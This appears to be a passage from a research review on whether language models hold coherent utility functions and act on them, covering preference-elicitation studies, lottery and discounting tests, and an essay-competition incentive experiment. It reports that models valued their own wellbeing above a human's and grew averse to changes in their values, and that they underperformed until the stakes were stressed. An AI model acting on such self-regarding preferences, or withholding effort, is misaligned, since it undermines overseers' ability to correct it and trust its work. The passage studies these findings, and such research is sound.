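| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

The models' own reports predicted their decisions poorly. The fitted costs did better, but they were estimated from those same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferral explains even if they didn't weigh the risks carefully.

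Putting the models' own probabilities in the prompt made them defer less and substantially changed their fitted costs. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed utility function, because an expected-utility maximiser that already held these beliefs would learn nothing from seeing them again. Some utility function described the choices under each prompt fairly well, but the function was different for each prompt.

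### Preferences over states of the world

The broadest claim that language models have utility functions comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 18 open and five proprietary models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$. To predict how often a model will choose $x$ over $y$, they divide the gap between the two averages by the combined spread,

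$$d=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}},$$

and take the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $d$. If a model picks $x$ over $y$ 84 percent of the time, the two utilities are one standard deviation apart. At 98 percent they are about two apart. The distances between utilities therefore come from how consistently the model answers, rather than from choices between gambles.

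More capable models gave more coherent answers. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas random answers would produce them in a quarter. The fitted utilities also predicted more of the choices as capability increased. However, the models could answer only "A" or "B", with no option for outcomes they couldn't compare.

The study's most direct test of expected utility used lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, as they did for other outcomes, and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. The two values were closer in more capable models. This was also true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of particular candidates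 winning.

Coherence in one kind of choice did not always extend to others. In free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o also discounted future money hyperbolically, so its discount rate fell as the delay grew. Suppose an agent values money that arrives in $n$ months at the amount divided by $1+n$. It prefers \$100 now to \$150 next month, but \$150 in 13 months to \$100 in 12. A year later, it will reverse the second choice, which an agent with a constant discount factor would never do.

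The paper's best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This figure depends on modeling the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country as $a\ln N+b$. If two countries have the same $a$ and their values of $b$ differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is 1.26 when $a$ is 1, but 10 when $a$ is 0.1. An extreme rate can therefore result from either low sensitivity to the number of lives or a strong preference between countries.

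Other researchers have found that models' answers shift with the form of the question. According to *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that scores for models' cultural values were highly unstable across formats and phrasings. *Style over Story* (2025) cites similar effects from the order of options. Mazeika and colleagues reduced the effect of order by asking each question in both orders. A model that always answers "A" then counts as indifferent, not as preferring the option listed first. Averaging over both orders gives a more stable ranking, but an agent at work usually sees a choice in only one form.

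### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They used seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the preference measurement, using policies and numbers of lives saved, grouped by religion, nationality and animal species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fit.

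The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. In each of 8,400 pairs of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the promises. The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6), so which outcome was promised made no detectable difference.

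When the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and of doing well, the models' texts won 76.8 percent of comparisons with texts written without that addition, so the models had not been writing as well as they could. When the prompt promised a harmful outcome, their texts won 40.5 percent of comparisons with texts written for a prompt that promised no outcome. The models therefore responded to some consequences, but developers probably train models to avoid harms of this kind.

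An agent that doubts the promise, or doubts that better writing would win, has no reason to try harder, so the result doesn't refute the rankings. Zhou and Ackerman also mention another 2026 study, in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Still, a model's high ranking of an outcome in a forced-choice test is not enough to predict that the model will work for it.

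Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the strongest systems of autumn 2026. Zhou and Ackerman tested the most recent ones, and several of those are small or open models. The trend Mazeika and colleagues found suggests stronger systems would be more coherent. It is harder to predict whether they would estimate their own chances of success accurately, since Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models were not generally better at this.

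### Calculated utilities and intended ones

The evidence that models calculate expected utilities is much weaker than the evidence that a utility function can describe their choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple linear predictors on the models' internal activations. In larger models, these predictors matched preferences almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the activations contain information about how highly the model ranks an outcome. This doesn't show that the model multiplies such values by probabilities and compares the totals, or that changing the values would change its choice. Yamin and colleagues say that their method describes only observable behaviour, not the mechanism behind it.

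The evidence is better on whether models use the utility function that people intend, and most of it suggests they don't. In the contract experiment, the models were instructed to maximise profit, which calls for accepting any contract with more than a 50 percent chance of success. The models set higher thresholds, which, taken at face value, means they were maximising something else. Their caution happened to help because it partly offset their overconfidence.

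In the medical experiments, the researchers stated the costs a model should use and then estimated the costs its new decisions implied. The estimates usually moved towards the stated costs but often stopped short or went too far. For GPT-5, they moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings with high reasoning and 25 percent with minimal reasoning. A model can make consistent decisions and still apply the wrong costs, which may help explain Moon's finding that small models barely follow a stated threshold even when they know the probability.

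Mazeika and colleagues also found preferences that developers presumably never intended. GPT-4o ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and larger models were more averse to future changes in their values. They note that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. Zhou and Ackerman's results are another reason not to assume that a model will act on such a ranking.

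An agent can also go wrong by estimating the user's utility function badly. Some agents ask a language model how much a person would pay for various items, fit a utility function to the answers and act on it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether one utility function can reproduce such answers. If a person would pay up to \$30 for an umbrella and up to \$50 for a lamp, they should be willing to pay up to \$20 to exchange the umbrella for the lamp. If the model's answer for the exchange is \$35 instead, an agent shopping for this person would pay \$30 more for the lamp if it had asked about the exchange, but not if it had asked about each item separately. The answers in the study were inconsistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function summarises them faithfully.
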